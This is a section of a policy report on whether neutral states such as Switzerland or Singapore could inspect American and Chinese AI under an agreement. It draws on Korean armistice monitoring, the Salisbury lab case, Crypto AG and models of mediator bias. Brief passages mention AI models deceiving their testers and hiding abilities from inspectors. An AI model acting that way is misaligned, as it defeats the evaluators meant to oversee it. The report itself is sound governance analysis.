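### Protecting the inspectors

The simplest protection is fixed funding, paid in advance. At $62 million a year, five years would cost $310 million, or $155 million from each power if they split it equally. Neither could then withhold money from the inspectorate after a bad report. But either could still put pressure on the inspecting state through trade, for example with a tariff on Swiss watches.

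A joint panel would spread responsibility for the findings. If inspectors from five countries all had to agree, a great power could block a finding by frightening one government, whereas it would have to influence three panel members if three votes were enough for a finding. The votes should also be secret, so that nobody knows whom to punish. Panels at the World Trade Organization (WTO) already keep their members' individual opinions anonymous.

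A power could also disable an inspection system by refusing to fill vacancies. The United States did this to the WTO's appeals body by blocking new appointments, and the body has had too few members to hear cases since December 2019. Inspectors' terms should therefore continue until their successors take over.

Publication rules can shorten the period in which a threat is useful. The agreement could fix the date of each report, require the inspected state's reply to be printed beside the finding, and bar the inspecting state's government from seeing the draft. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that giving up a choice can strengthen a negotiator's position. If Switzerland can't change a report, China and the United States have less reason to threaten it before publication. But they have to believe that Switzerland can't, and a government that appoints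 the chief inspector will struggle to convince them.

Automatic reporting would remove most of the delay. If a camera or a seal sent its readings to both powers at once, no one could pressure the inspectors to withhold them. This would work well for detecting missing chips, but not for judging a developer's excuse for a gap in its logs. The devices would also have to send only what the agreement allowed.

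Inspectors would be harder to intimidate if their own government couldn't recall them. They could serve one long term with a guaranteed salary and pension, so they wouldn't need to please a minister to get their next job. Inspectors working in the United States or China would also need diplomatic immunity. In December 2018, after Canada arrested a Huawei executive at America's request, China detained two Canadians, neither of whom had immunity, and held them for almost three years.

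A fixed term may not protect the head of an inspectorate from pressure. In 2002, the United States led a successful campaign to remove José Bustani, the Brazilian director-general of the OPCW, long before his term ended. Washington accused him of mismanagement. He said he was removed because he was trying to bring Iraq into the chemical weapons treaty, which could have complicated the American case for war. An international tribunal later ruled his dismissal unlawful and awarded him compensation, but he did not return to the job. Since then, the United States has also imposed personal sanctions on judges and prosecutors of the International Criminal Court. An agreement between the two powers would have to rule out both tactics.

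### Protecting the home state

All five protections mainly shield the inspectors and their findings. Only joint panels also give the inspectors' home state some protection from retaliation. In 2010, China froze political contacts and trade talks with Norway after the Norwegian Nobel Committee gave its peace prize to the Chinese dissident Liu Xiaobo, even though Norway's government doesn't choose the winners. Relations returned to normal only in December 2016, after Norway promised not to support actions that undermined China's core interests.

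The two powers could promise not to retaliate against the inspecting state. The promise would be useful but hard to enforce, because a power can always give another reason for a tariff. A compensation fund might help more. Both powers could pay into it in advance, and independent judges could compensate the inspecting state for new trade barriers that appeared within, say, a year of an adverse finding, without having to prove a motive. But replacing lost exports could take billions, and money wouldn't replace spare parts for fighter jets if a power withheld them.

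Another answer is to make the inspectors fully independent of the state. If the Swiss government can't recall the inspectors, cut their pay or see their reports early, it is no longer really responsible for them. They would look much more like an international inspectorate based in Switzerland. China might still blame Switzerland, as it blamed Norway, but the Swiss government would have a more convincing defence.

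### Does exposure to both powers make a state fair?

Supporters of neutral inspectors can argue that a state that needs both powers has a strong reason to treat them equally, because it can't risk serving one against the other. This argument is stronger for Singapore than for Switzerland, which has much more to fear from Washington than from Beijing.

A state can treat both powers equally and still fail as an inspector. Suppose Singapore has good evidence that China has hidden a data centre. China may punish Singapore for accusing it, and the United States may punish Singapore for clearing China. Singapore's safest option is to report that the evidence was inconclusive. It would have the same reason to be vague about an American violation, so it would treat both powers equally while helping whichever one was cheating.

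Narrower reports would leave a frightened government less room to be vague. The agreement could require inspectors to publish, for example, that a site declared 100,000 chips and that they found 97,000, leaving the two powers to decide whether that was a violation. Singapore could defend a count more easily than an accusation. But research logs and interviews often yield no number to publish, so the government would have the most freedom to be vague when reporting on them.

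## Whether Washington and Beijing would believe the findings

Inspectors who publish an honest count still have to convince their readers. Suppose Swiss inspectors find 97,000 chips at a Chinese site that declared 100,000. The site's managers know whether chips are missing, but China's leaders may not, because a company or a provincial government could have deceived them too. Washington has to decide whether to believe the shortfall and, in other years, whether to believe a report that nothing is missing. Other governments have to decide which power to support. No AI inspectorate has faced these audiences, but Switzerland has been in a similar position, first in Korea.

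### The neutral commission in Korea

The Korean armistice of July 1953 barred both sides from bringing in more troops or weapons. The UN Command, the American-led force that fought for South Korea, had wanted the two sides to inspect each other without restrictions. North Korea and China refused. In December 1951 they proposed inspectors from countries that had stayed out of the war, according to *Die Schweiz und die NNSC* (Zala, Steiner and Bär, 2023). Neutral inspection was therefore a weaker substitute for the mutual inspection they had refused.

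Each side in the Korean War chose its own neutrals. The UN Command nominated Sweden, Switzerland and Norway, and the northern side nominated Poland, Czechoslovakia and the Soviet Union. The UN Command would not accept the Soviet Union, so each side dropped one country. The armistice text, which USC's US-China Institute reproduces, defined neutral nations as those whose combat forces had not taken part in the war, a definition that Poland and Czechoslovakia could easily meet even though they were Soviet allies.

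Max Petitpierre, the Swiss foreign minister, warned the cabinet a year before the Korean armistice that the Swiss would be "the neutrals of a warring party". The cabinet still found it hard to refuse to help supervise the armistice, because Switzerland justified its neutrality partly by offering such services.

The four countries formed the Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission, with one senior officer each and nobody to break a tie. Each pair of countries supplied half the officers in each of the commission's twenty inspection teams. Ten teams were stationed at the ports, airfields and railway stations through which the armistice allowed troops and weapons to pass, five in the North and five in the South. The other ten were mobile and waited to investigate violations reported elsewhere.

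Jonsson (2006) describes in *The Foundation of the MAC and the NNSC* how North Korea made the inspections nearly useless. The teams had to announce a check two hours ahead and could not see original documents. Whatever they checked matched North Korea's declarations exactly. At the border town of Sinuiju, the head of the Swedish delegation saw boxes of apples at one station and scrap metal at another. A Swedish delegate told the commission that "in the North, the inspection teams have seen and heard nothing."

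In October 1953, the UN Command asked for a mobile team to visit Uiju airfield, where it believed North Korea had brought in fighter jets hidden in crates. The Polish and Czechoslovak members delayed the visit. When the team arrived, it found no crates. The Swiss member asked for the airfield's logbook, to see whether the fighters there had arrived before or after the armistice, and the base commander refused. The Polish and Czechoslovak members wanted to report that the planes had been there during the war. The Swedes and Swiss would not sign, so the commission sent no report.

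The South became restrictive too. From April 1954 its officials also stopped showing original documents. In his 1956 final report, *Schlussbericht des Chefs der schweizerischen NNSC-Delegation, Minister Real* (Real 2023), the head of the Swiss delegation, Fritz Real, described "massive" restrictions in the South. The UN Command justified these mainly as a way to avoid clashes with South Koreans, whose government was hostile to the commission. It sometimes offered inspectors a view from a helicopter instead of an inspection on the ground. But Time magazine told American readers in 1956 that inspectors "freely ranged South Korea" while Communist members obstructed them in the North.

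On 31 May 1956, the UN Command announced that it would suspend inspections in the South. It blamed North Korean violations and the Polish and Czechoslovak inspectors. Its representative complained that the North had submitted 162 reports on weapons, none of which mentioned aircraft, while his own side had submitted 1,969. On the evening of 8 June he gave the commission until the next day to pull its teams out of three southern ports. The commission met after midnight and recalled all its teams, including those in the North.

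Real thought that the UN Command's main concern was military, and that South Korean pressure and impatience with slow Swiss and Swedish diplomacy added to it. He also noted that most of the accusations against the Poles and Czechoslovaks dated from before the autumn of 1955. A year after the inspections ended, the UN Command stopped observing the ban on new weapons. By then the United States had announced that it would send atomic warheads to South Korea. So the inspections may have ended partly because they made it harder to bring in new weapons.

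### Why the Swiss reports changed so little

Washington believed the Swiss and Swedes, at least when they confirmed what it already thought. The US Department of State's *Memorandum of a Conversation, Department of State, Washington, January 25, 1956* (1956) records that a senior American official cited their reports as evidence that the teams could not inspect properly in North Korea. He also said that the Communists had brought in about 450 aircraft. The teams could not have established that number themselves, so the Americans relied on other sources for it.

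American officials thought that neutrality also made the Swiss and Swedes too cautious. In *Memorandum of a Conversation, Department of State, Washington, May 4, 1956* (1956), Robert Murphy, another senior official, says the two countries were unlikely to threaten to leave because they worried about their neutrality. The Swiss had a respectable reason to stay, since they had accepted the job from both sides and did not think they could give it up at the request of one. But inspectors who cannot leave have little leverage over a host that obstructs them.

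The neutral commission in Korea failed largely because of its rules, and an AI agreement could avoid some of them. If inspectors could demand original records and choose sites without notice, a government could not easily control what they saw. Using a single inspecting state would also avoid the commission's split into two hostile pairs. But the United States and China would have to agree on that state, and the Korean negotiators reached agreement only by letting each side name its own inspecting states.

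The commission still exists. Poland, Sweden and Switzerland report on an April meeting in Warsaw in their *2026 Joint Statement by Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission Member States*. But although the officers' duties hadn't changed, North Korea forced out the Czech delegation in 1993 and the Polish one in 1995, after both countries had stopped being Communist. An AI inspectorate could meet the same objection if an election or a new trade agreement moved Switzerland or Singapore closer to the United States or China.

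### A Swiss laboratory and the Salisbury poisoning

In March 2018, Sergei Skripal, a former Russian military intelligence officer, and his daughter were found poisoned in the English city of Salisbury. Britain said Russia had used Novichok, a nerve agent developed in the Soviet Union, and asked the OPCW to check the identification. According to the OPCW's *Incident in Salisbury UK* (2018), four designated laboratories analysed the samples. The organisation keeps the names of such laboratories secret. On 12 April it confirmed Britain's identification but did not say who had used the poison.

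Two days later, Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, said Moscow had confidential information from one of the laboratories, Switzerland's Spiez Laboratory. He said Spiez had found a different agent, BZ, and a chemical used to make it. According to PBS's *Watchdog agency chief rejects Russian claim of 2nd nerve agent*, he added that NATO countries had possessed BZ and that Russia had never developed it. If Spiez had found BZ in the Salisbury samples, the British case would have looked much weaker.

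The OPCW replied that Lavrov had described a control sample. To check laboratories' work, the organisation gives them samples whose contents it knows. Its own laboratory had put 3Q, the BZ ingredient, into one of these, and the chemical had nothing to do with Salisbury. Even the Russian state news agency, TASS, carried this explanation.

The Spiez laboratory could say much less. A spokesman told Russian media that it was contractually bound to keep its OPCW work confidential and could neither confirm nor deny the claim, according to Arms Control Law's *Novichok between opinion and fact* (2018). It did say it had no doubt that Britain's laboratory at Porton Down had identified Novichok. Most chemists would probably call that a technical opinion, but Moscow could present it as taking sides.

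Confidentiality is meant to protect laboratories from pressure, but here it also stopped the one laboratory Lavrov had named from correcting him, and the OPCW took four days to do so. A Swiss AI laboratory could easily end up in the same position. If it received a Chinese model and several control models, one of them deliberately given the ability to attack power grids, someone could leak that control model's result and attribute it to the Chinese model. To correct the claim, the laboratory would need permission in advance to say which model the result came from.

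The attempt to spy on Spiez was separate from Lavrov's claim. The Dutch caught the four Russian officers the day before he spoke, with train tickets to Switzerland for the following week, so Moscow can't have learned of the Spiez analysis from that trip. Swiss intelligence said it had worked with its Dutch and British counterparts to stop an operation against the laboratory. Russia denied any wrongdoing. A government that expects a finding against it could use a laboratory's files to learn what is coming and to pick out details that will confuse the public.

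The OPCW's findings on the 2018 Salisbury poisoning probably didn't change many governments' minds. More than twenty countries had already expelled Russian officials in late March, weeks before the laboratories' results came out, and Russia continued to deny responsibility after they did. On 4 April, the OPCW's council had rejected a Russian proposal for a joint investigation with Britain. China was one of the few countries that voted for it, which suggests Beijing might want the accused state to take part in any investigation, though it may only have been supporting Russia.

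Singapore also has an OPCW designated laboratory, at DSO National Laboratories, its defence research organisation. So do the United States, China and Russia, so designation doesn't indicate neutrality. Laboratories earn it by passing regular tests on samples whose contents they don't know, and lose it if they do badly. The OPCW sends the same material to more than one designated laboratory. A government that distrusts Switzerland can check whether a laboratory elsewhere got the same result, and a matching result is probably a better reason to believe a chemical analysis than Swiss foreign policy is.

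### The cipher company in Zug

The governments that bought weakened encryption machines from the Swiss company Crypto AG relied on Switzerland's reputation without any such check. The CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, bought the company together in 1970 and hid their ownership behind a foundation in Liechtenstein. Most employees did not know who owned it.

The owners influenced the design of the encryption itself, so they didn't need to plant a transmitter in the machines. Messages looked scrambled to the customer, but American and German codebreakers could read them far more easily than they should have. Some friendly governments received secure versions, while Iran, Argentina and many other countries received weakened ones. A customer who tested a machine would see it working as promised, because weak encryption looks the same as strong encryption from outside.

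People suspected the company long before there was proof. In 1992, Iran arrested one of its salesmen, Hans Bühler, and held him for nine months. He apparently knew nothing about the owners. After his release he began to ask questions in public, but a Swiss police investigation found no proof of manipulation. The BND sold its share in 1993 to the CIA, which remained an owner until 2018. Journalists from *The Washington Post*, the German broadcaster ZDF and the Swiss broadcaster SRF published the full story in February 2020.

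The Swiss parliamentary committee that oversees the intelligence services reported on its inquiry that November. It found that Swiss intelligence had known about the foreign owners since 1993. The service had also known that the exported machines were weak, and it later obtained the information it needed to read messages from them itself. The committee regarded this as cooperation with American intelligence and thought Swiss law allowed it. It mainly criticised the service for not informing its political superiors. The defence minister learned of the arrangement only in 2019.

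In one way this is worse for Switzerland than if ministers had approved everything, because a Swiss government could sincerely promise Beijing that no one was passing inspection data to Washington and be wrong for decades. Beijing would therefore have little reason to trust a cabinet promise unless outsiders had access to the inspectorate's systems. Singapore has no known scandal like this one, but its intelligence services disclose much less than Switzerland's, and no parliamentary committee there has published a comparable inquiry.

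The inquiry is also some evidence in Switzerland's favour, because parliament published embarrassing conclusions about its own state within nine months. But the inquiry began only after journalists found the documents, 27 years after Swiss intelligence learned who owned the company.

### When a biased messenger is more believable

The political scientist Andrew Kydd shows that inspectors shouldn't always be as impartial as possible, though the three cases suggest they should. His paper *Which Side Are You On?* (2003) models a dispute in which one country doesn't know whether its opponent would rather fight than give way. A mediator who knows the answer can tell that country.

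A country has more reason to believe a mediator who favours it than one who cares only about preventing war. Suppose the mediator says, "Your opponent will fight, so offer more." A mediator who cares only about preventing war has a reason to say this even if the opponent is bluffing, since a better offer makes war less likely either way, so the country learns nothing from the advice. A mediator who favours the country would want it to hold out against a bluff, so if that mediator advises a concession, the opponent is probably serious. When Russia, which was friendly to Serbia, urged it to accept NATO's terms in 1999, the advice may have carried weight for this reason.

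In *When Can Mediators Build Trust?* (2006), Kydd considers a different problem. Two countries would both gain from cooperating, but each fears that the other plans to exploit it, and a mediator can tell each whether the other is trustworthy. A strongly biased mediator is little use because it would vouch for its friend even if the friend planned to cheat. The countries can believe a fairly even-handed mediator, provided it cares enough about cheating to report it. A mediator that wants cooperation no matter what will vouch for both countries, even if one plans to cheat.

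An AI inspector's job is more like the 2006 problem, since the inspector tells each power whether the other is keeping its promise. Wanting the agreement to survive no matter what is then a greater danger for Switzerland or Singapore than secretly preferring one power. The Polish and Czechoslovak officers in Korea behaved a little like this in 1956. Real was surprised that they hardly ever complained about the restrictions in the South, and he thought they kept quiet to preserve the commission.

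Kydd's 2003 result still matters for unwelcome news. Washington would be most likely to believe a report clearing a Chinese developer if it came from an inspector who had hoped to catch China cheating. By that reasoning, Singapore's place in Pax Silica could make its clean reports on China more believable to Americans, but also make its adverse findings easier for Beijing to dismiss. No single country can have the bias that would make it most credible to both governments.

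One way to make the findings more believable is to put inspectors with opposite sympathies on the same team and let each publish a separate opinion. The Korean armistice let individual officers file their own reports but treated these as "information only". If an officer from communist Poland had reported illegal fighter planes at Uiju, in North Korea, hardly anyone would have doubted him. An AI agreement could give such dissenting reports more weight, especially when inspectors contradict the power they are closest to.

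Inspection also differs from mediation because an inspector can show evidence, while the listener in Kydd's models has only the mediator's word. An inspector can publish serial numbers, keep camera footage and let someone else recount the chips. The inspector's preferences then matter much less. They matter most for judgements that nobody can easily repeat, such as whether an engineer seemed to be lying or whether a gap in the logs had an innocent cause.

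### How much a report should change someone's mind

An example with invented numbers shows how doubt about the inspectors affects the credibility of their reports. Suppose an American official thinks any given Chinese site has a 10% chance of violating the agreement. Inspectors detect 80% of violations and wrongly report a violation at 5% of compliant sites.

Out of 2,000 sites, 200 would be in violation. The inspectors would catch 160 of them and miss 40. Of the 1,800 innocent sites, they would clear 1,710 and wrongly accuse 90. Of their 250 adverse findings, 160 (64%) would be correct, and of their 1,750 clean reports, 40 (2.3%) would be wrong. A clean report should therefore reduce the official's suspicion from 10% to 2.3%, and an adverse one should raise it to 64%.

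If the inspecting state gives in to threats over tariffs or weapons and turns 30% of adverse findings into clean reports, 75 findings change, of which 48 were correct and 27 were mistaken. The number of clean reports rises to 1,825, and 88 of them (4.8%) cover sites in violation. Of the 175 remaining adverse findings, 112 are correct, which is still 64%.

Suppression therefore makes clean reports about half as reassuring but leaves published adverse findings as believable as before. This assumes that threats stop correct and mistaken findings equally often. If guilty governments threaten harder than innocent ones, published adverse findings also become somewhat less reliable. For example, if threats suppressed 40% of correct findings and 10% of mistaken ones, an adverse finding would mean a 54% chance of a violation.

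Some readers may instead fear that the inspectors invent violations. If the official believed that they accused 20% of innocent sites rather than 5%, an adverse finding would mean only a 31% chance of violation. The meaning of a clean report would hardly change. The official's starting opinion also matters, and a more suspicious colleague who began at 50% would draw different conclusions from the same reports.

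| What the reader believes about the inspectors | Starting suspicion | Chance of violation after a clean report | After an adverse finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| They report honestly | 10% | 2.3% | 64% |
| They suppress 30% of adverse findings | 10% | 4.8% | 64% |
| They accuse 20% of innocent sites | 10% | 2.7% | 31% |
| They report honestly | 50% | 17% | 94% |
| They suppress 30% of adverse findings | 50% | 31% | 94% |
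| They accuse 20% of innocent sites | 50% | 20% | 80% |

Even if the suspicious official considered the inspectors perfectly honest, he would still see a 17% chance of cheating after a clean report. Inspectors even more trustworthy than the Swiss could not reassure him much further, but better detection would. If the inspectors caught 95% of violations, a clean report would lower his estimate to 5%.

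An inspecting state can also face more pressure from one side than the other. Suppose Chinese officials think Switzerland depends so much on the United States that it suppresses 60% of its findings against American developers but none of its findings against Chinese ones. With the original 10% suspicion, a clean report would leave a 7.2% chance of violation at an American site and a 2.3% chance at a Chinese one. Beijing could reasonably complain that inspection reassured Washington more than it reassured China.

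A second opinion helps most when the first laboratory reports a violation. If another laboratory with the same error rates also finds one, the original official's estimate of the chance of a violation rises from 64% to about 97%. That holds only if the two laboratories make unrelated mistakes. Two teams that use the same flawed test or read the same forged log will reach the same wrong conclusion.

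### What Americans and Chinese say about outside evaluators

Neither government seems to have said publicly whether it would accept findings from Swiss or Singaporean inspectors. Nobody appears to have surveyed American or Chinese officials, or the public in either country, about which inspectors they would believe. Statements by officials and experts about evaluators in general are only indirect evidence.

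Some in the American industry want more outside access. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposes that independent evaluators work inside AI developers and see models while they are still in training. Poe Zhao, a technology analyst interviewed by the Indian Express, likens this to an employee's access. But Amodei would combine it with measures to keep America ahead, such as blocking chip sales to China. Zhao expects Beijing to judge any such proposal partly by how it would affect Chinese companies.

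The US government has been wary even of its own evaluators. Asia Society reports that the White House removed the new head of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the main federal body for testing models, four days after he started in April 2026. The reason was his earlier job at Anthropic. In June, officials reportedly told the center to pause publishing its evaluations while the government implemented a new executive order. The order sets up voluntary tests of advanced models' hacking abilities, using a classified benchmark.

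If a few years at an American company can disqualify an American official, Washington would probably examine foreign inspectors' careers closely. Secret benchmarks would also be a problem, because a Swiss laboratory could report that a model had passed the laboratory's own test, but not whether the model was below the American government's threshold, unless Washington revealed it.

Chinese experts object mainly to being judged by American rules. AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* collects several of their views from May 2026. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University supports exchanges on model evaluation and red-teaming, provided they are mutual, but says China would not accept review frameworks "defined unilaterally by the US". She also wants countries outside the small group of leading AI powers to help govern AI. That could include a third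 state, though she doesn't propose one as an inspector.

Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University suggests technical exchanges on safety evaluation, and parallel exercises in which each country works through a possible AI emergency. Both would let Chinese and American experts compare methods without any inspections. They might also make later findings easier to believe, because people who have agreed on how to run a test have fewer grounds for rejecting its result.

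Chinese regulators can inspect training data and algorithms, and a national framework now warns that models may deceive the people testing them. But Zhao points out that no independent evaluator has a right to continuing access while a Chinese company trains a model, so a foreign inspector would be asking for access that independent Chinese experts don't have.

Beijing could dismiss a Swiss finding as it has dismissed an American accusation. On 8 September 2026, three US agencies accused six Chinese companies of copying American models by collecting their output, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. China called the accusation "groundless" (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*).

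Sun Chenghao, also of Tsinghua, told Lim and Kok that the two powers could set up a system for reporting AI incidents without trusting each other first, as long as they admitted that both are vulnerable. Counting chips may also require little trust, if each side can check the count. A report based on interviews and research logs depends more on trust, because readers have to rely on the person who wrote it.

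Even if a report is convincing, each government needs a body that can understand it and act on it. Asia Society argues that neither has one. The American center has the technical experts but no power over companies, and China has no clearly empowered evaluator of frontier AI. If a Swiss team reported that a model was hiding an ability, the officials deciding how to respond might have to ask the company that built it whether the Swiss were right.

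## How other neutral and non-aligned states compare

If Washington and Beijing couldn't agree on Switzerland or Singapore, they could choose another state. Austria and Ireland are neutral members of the European Union. India and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) have larger roles in AI, though both belong to the American-led group Pax Silica. Malaysia has dozens of data centres, and Brazil is a large country outside Pax Silica. None of these governments appears to have offered to inspect American or Chinese AI, so the best evidence is their record in other fields.

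### Austria and Ireland

Austria made neutrality part of its constitutional law in 1955, and Vienna has hosted the International Atomic Energy Agency since 1957. Ireland's neutrality is mostly government policy. EU membership leaves both with less freedom than Switzerland. EU sanctions bind every member and require the unanimous agreement of member governments. Either country could have blocked the Xinjiang sanctions of 2021, but neither did. If the EU sanctioned China over Taiwan, Austria and Ireland would have to veto the sanctions or apply them while their inspectors were in Chinese data centres.

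VOA lists neither country among the signatories of November's San Francisco Declaration, but the EU belongs to Pax Silica. EU membership gives them some protection from pressure. The United States generally sets one tariff for the whole EU, so it can't easily single out Austria as it did Switzerland in 2025. China, however, has put pressure on an individual member. When Lithuania let Taiwan open an office under its own name in 2021, Chinese customs stopped clearing Lithuanian goods. The EU took the case to the World Trade Organization and later let it lapse.

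Austria's experience is mostly as a host. The nuclear inspectors in Vienna and their laboratory outside the city belong to the International Atomic Energy Agency, and Austria has apparently trained no AI model as large as Switzerland's Apertus. Its security record would also worry American developers. In 2018, Austrian police raided the country's domestic intelligence agency and took confidential data, and foreign intelligence services then shared less with it.

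Ireland's record as a regulator is more useful. Many American technology companies have their European headquarters in Dublin, so Ireland's Data Protection Commission enforces EU privacy law against them. In 2023 it fined Meta €1.2 billion for sending Europeans' data to the United States. In 2025 it fined TikTok, whose parent company is Chinese, €530 million over transfers to China. TikTok had told the commission that it did not store Europeans' data on Chinese servers, and admitted only weeks before the decision that it had stored some there. An AI inspector would have to deal with similar false assurances.

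The Meta case also shows a weakness, because the Irish commission had proposed no fine and the other European regulators overruled it. A few American companies pay a large share of Ireland's corporation tax, and the Irish government once went to court to avoid collecting €13 billion from Apple. This doesn't prove that the commission was lenient with Meta, but Beijing would certainly cite it if Irish inspectors cleared OpenAI.

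### Sweden, Finland and how long neutrality lasts

Sweden and Finland would once have been obvious candidates. Both applied to join NATO in May 2022, three months after Russia invaded Ukraine. Finland joined in 2023 and Sweden in 2024, although Sweden had stayed out of wars since 1814. If China had accepted Swedish inspectors in 2021, by 2024 its inspectors would have been from a country allied with the United States.

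Of the five best-known neutral or non-aligned countries in Western Europe at the end of the Cold War, Sweden and Finland have joined NATO, while Austria, Ireland and Switzerland have stayed out. Two departures in about thirty years don't make another likely in any given year. But Sweden and Finland applied together after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, and an AI agreement would most need its inspectors during a crisis of that kind.

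A state can keep its monitoring role after it gives up neutrality. Swedish officers still serve on the neutral commission in Korea, even though Sweden has joined NATO. However, the American side had chosen Sweden for the commission, and joining NATO brought Sweden closer to that side. An AI agreement should specify in advance what happens if an inspecting state joins an alliance. For example, it could let either power ask for a replacement.

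### India and the UAE

India has far more engineers than Switzerland or Singapore, and it set up an AI safety institute in 2025. It is also harder to pressure, because its exports are small relative to its economy. Its government held out for months against some of the highest American tariffs, which EY's *Reciprocal tariffs announced by US government in April 2025* (2026) puts at up to 50% on many Indian goods until a deal in February 2026 that provided for 18%. India's rate fell to 10% after the US Supreme Court ruling that month, according to The New Indian Express' *Malaysia exits US reciprocal trade deal after Supreme Court ruling*.

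Beijing would almost certainly object to India as an inspector. Indian and Chinese soldiers killed each other on their disputed border in 2020, and India then banned TikTok and dozens of other Chinese apps. India also meets regularly with the United States, Japan and Australia in the Quad, a group that China regards as an attempt to contain it. India's signing of the San Francisco Declaration gave Beijing one more reason to object. Beijing might accept individual Indian engineers on a mixed team, but probably not a team that reported to the Indian government.

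The UAE has money, computing power and some experience of training large models. *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (Almazrouei et al., 2023) describes how a government institute in Abu Dhabi trained a model with 180 billion parameters on 3.5 trillion tokens. By the rule of thumb used for Apertus, the training took about 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations, 60% of what the Swiss model needed two years later. In May 2025, the UAE and the United States announced an AI campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts.

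Most of the campus's chips will come from American companies under American licences. The UAE had to loosen its ties with China to get such chips. G42, the country's main AI company, removed equipment made by the Chinese firm Huawei and sold its shares in Chinese companies, and Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024. Both powers still have reason to doubt the UAE, because some members of the US Congress worry about G42's old links to China, and Beijing has seen the UAE drop Chinese partners under American pressure.

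Another problem is that the UAE is spending billions to become an AI power, whereas Singapore can argue that it has little use for a rival's training methods. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the chairman of the Emirati AI company G42, has also served as the country's national security adviser. The UAE would have to show that nothing its inspectors learned at Chinese or American labs reached G42, which few outsiders could check.

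### Malaysia's promise to Washington

Malaysia's foreign policy is officially non-aligned, but its October 2025 trade agreement with the United States went much further than anything Singapore has signed. Under Article 5.2 of the *Agreement Between the United States of America and Malaysia on Reciprocal Trade* (2025), reproduced by The American Presidency Project, Malaysia would "align with all unilateral export controls in force by the United States". It would also keep its companies from undermining those controls and cooperate in restricting their dealings with firms on the American blacklist. Under those terms, a Malaysian inspector who found smuggled Nvidia chips in a Chinese data centre could hardly have treated them as outside her government's responsibility.

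Malaysia's trade ministry (MITI) read the article as less demanding. MITI's *Frequently Asked Questions About the Malaysia–USA's Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* (2025) describes it as a promise to cooperate on sensitive goods, subject to Malaysian law. The article does leave the method to Malaysia's "domestic regulatory process", but aligning with every American control is a much bigger promise than cooperating. The ministry apparently had doubts too, since in January 2026 it was still checking whether the agreement fitted Malaysia's "neutral and non-aligned policy", according to Malay Mail's *Miti reviews ART's impact on sovereignty, market access and regulations* (2026).

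The promise never took effect because Malaysia never ratified the agreement, which was to enter into force 60 days after both governments certified that they had completed their legal procedures, according to Griffith University's *Malaysia and the United States*. After the Supreme Court ruling, trade minister Johari Abdul Ghani called the agreement "null and void" in Malay Mail's *Johari* (2026). By June the official position sounded less final. The Star's *Malaysia-US trade rises 10.1% despite unratified pact, Johari tells Parliament* (2026) described the pact only as unratified.

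Malaysia has since moved towards American policy without the agreement. Its second finance minister said "We will comply" when asked about the American chip rule of November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*. The government also promised to tell data centres not to serve companies that Washington had blacklisted. Malaysia has a lot to lose. *Why Malaysia's 10% US tariff advantage may be short lived* (Yusof, 2026) explains that the country's 10% American tariff, lower than Singapore's 12.5%, depends on promised forced-labour reforms. But industry insiders estimate that about half of Malaysia's 1.4 gigawatts of data-centre capacity serves the Chinese market, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*.

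Malaysia also lacks basic information. In November, it had 55 data centres in operation out of 117 approved projects, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs tilt Malaysia’s data centres towards American giants* (2026). On 1 December, Johari told parliament, "We do not even know who is importing these chips," and said he had asked Washington for a list of buyers, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*.

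Since July 2025, Malaysian law has required a permit to export American AI chips, but it requires no licence to import them. An official who approves the export of 500 chips therefore can't tell whether 500 or 5,000 remain in the country. Malaysia could fix this within a year or two by registering imports. Until then, it is a weak candidate to count chips for an AI inspectorate, which would have to count the chips in Malaysia too.

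### Brazil

Brazil did not sign the San Francisco Declaration and belongs to BRICS with China. It is also one of five countries on the American chip-diversion list. Ryan Fedasiuk, an American policy researcher interviewed in Hindustan Times' *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use*, called Brazil "the outlier" on that list. He said he didn't follow the country closely, but thought Washington might be worried about its growing data centres and its looser rules on disclosing who operates a company.

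Brazil has shown that it can withstand American pressure. In 2025, Trump imposed tariffs of 50% on many Brazilian goods, largely because Brazil was prosecuting its former president, Jair Bolsonaro, over an attempted coup. The United States also sanctioned the judge in charge of the case. The court convicted Bolsonaro anyway, and that November Trump lifted the extra tariff on coffee, beef and other foods. The judges showed the independence an AI inspectorate would need, but a government might be less willing to resist pressure over another country's missing chips than over its own constitution.

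Brazil also has rare experience of inspection between rivals. Since 1991, Brazil and Argentina have inspected each other's nuclear sites through a joint agency. In 2004, Brazil hid parts of its uranium centrifuges from international inspectors to protect the design, and the two sides agreed on a way to account for the uranium without a full view of the machines. An AI inspector would need similar compromises over model weights. However, Brazil has not trained a frontier model, and China, its largest trading partner, has leverage over it that the Bolsonaro case did not test.

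### The candidates compared

Each entry names its source, and blanks mark points on which comparable evidence is lacking.

| State | Alignment | Capacity | Exposure | Acceptability to both powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austria | Did not sign the San Francisco Declaration, per VOA | | In June 2026 the US proposed a 10% tariff on EU goods, per Bloomberg | |
| Ireland | Did not sign, per VOA | | Same proposed EU tariff, per Bloomberg | |
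| Sweden and Finland | Pax Silica members, per The National | | Same proposed EU tariff, per Bloomberg | |
| India | Signed, per VOA | | Many exports faced US tariffs of up to 50%, per EY | China opposes closed AI groupings, per VOA |
| UAE | Signed, per VOA | Trained a 180-billion-parameter model, per Almazrouei and colleagues | | Same Chinese objection, per VOA |
| Malaysia | Did not ratify its promise to follow US export controls, per Griffith University | Does not know who imports AI chips, per The Straits Times | About half of data-centre capacity serves the Chinese market, per The Straits Times | US sees a chip-diversion risk, per Morrison Foerster |
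| Brazil | Did not sign, per VOA | Looser rules on disclosing who operates companies, per Hindustan Times | Most advanced chip imports need a US licence, per The National Law Review | US sees a chip-diversion risk, per Morrison Foerster |

The last column has the least evidence because neither the United States nor China appears to have said which of these states it would accept. None of these states looks clearly better than Switzerland. Austria and Ireland come closest, but they have less freedom over sanctions and have shown less ability to examine AI hardware.

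### When six countries offered to verify a nuclear test halt

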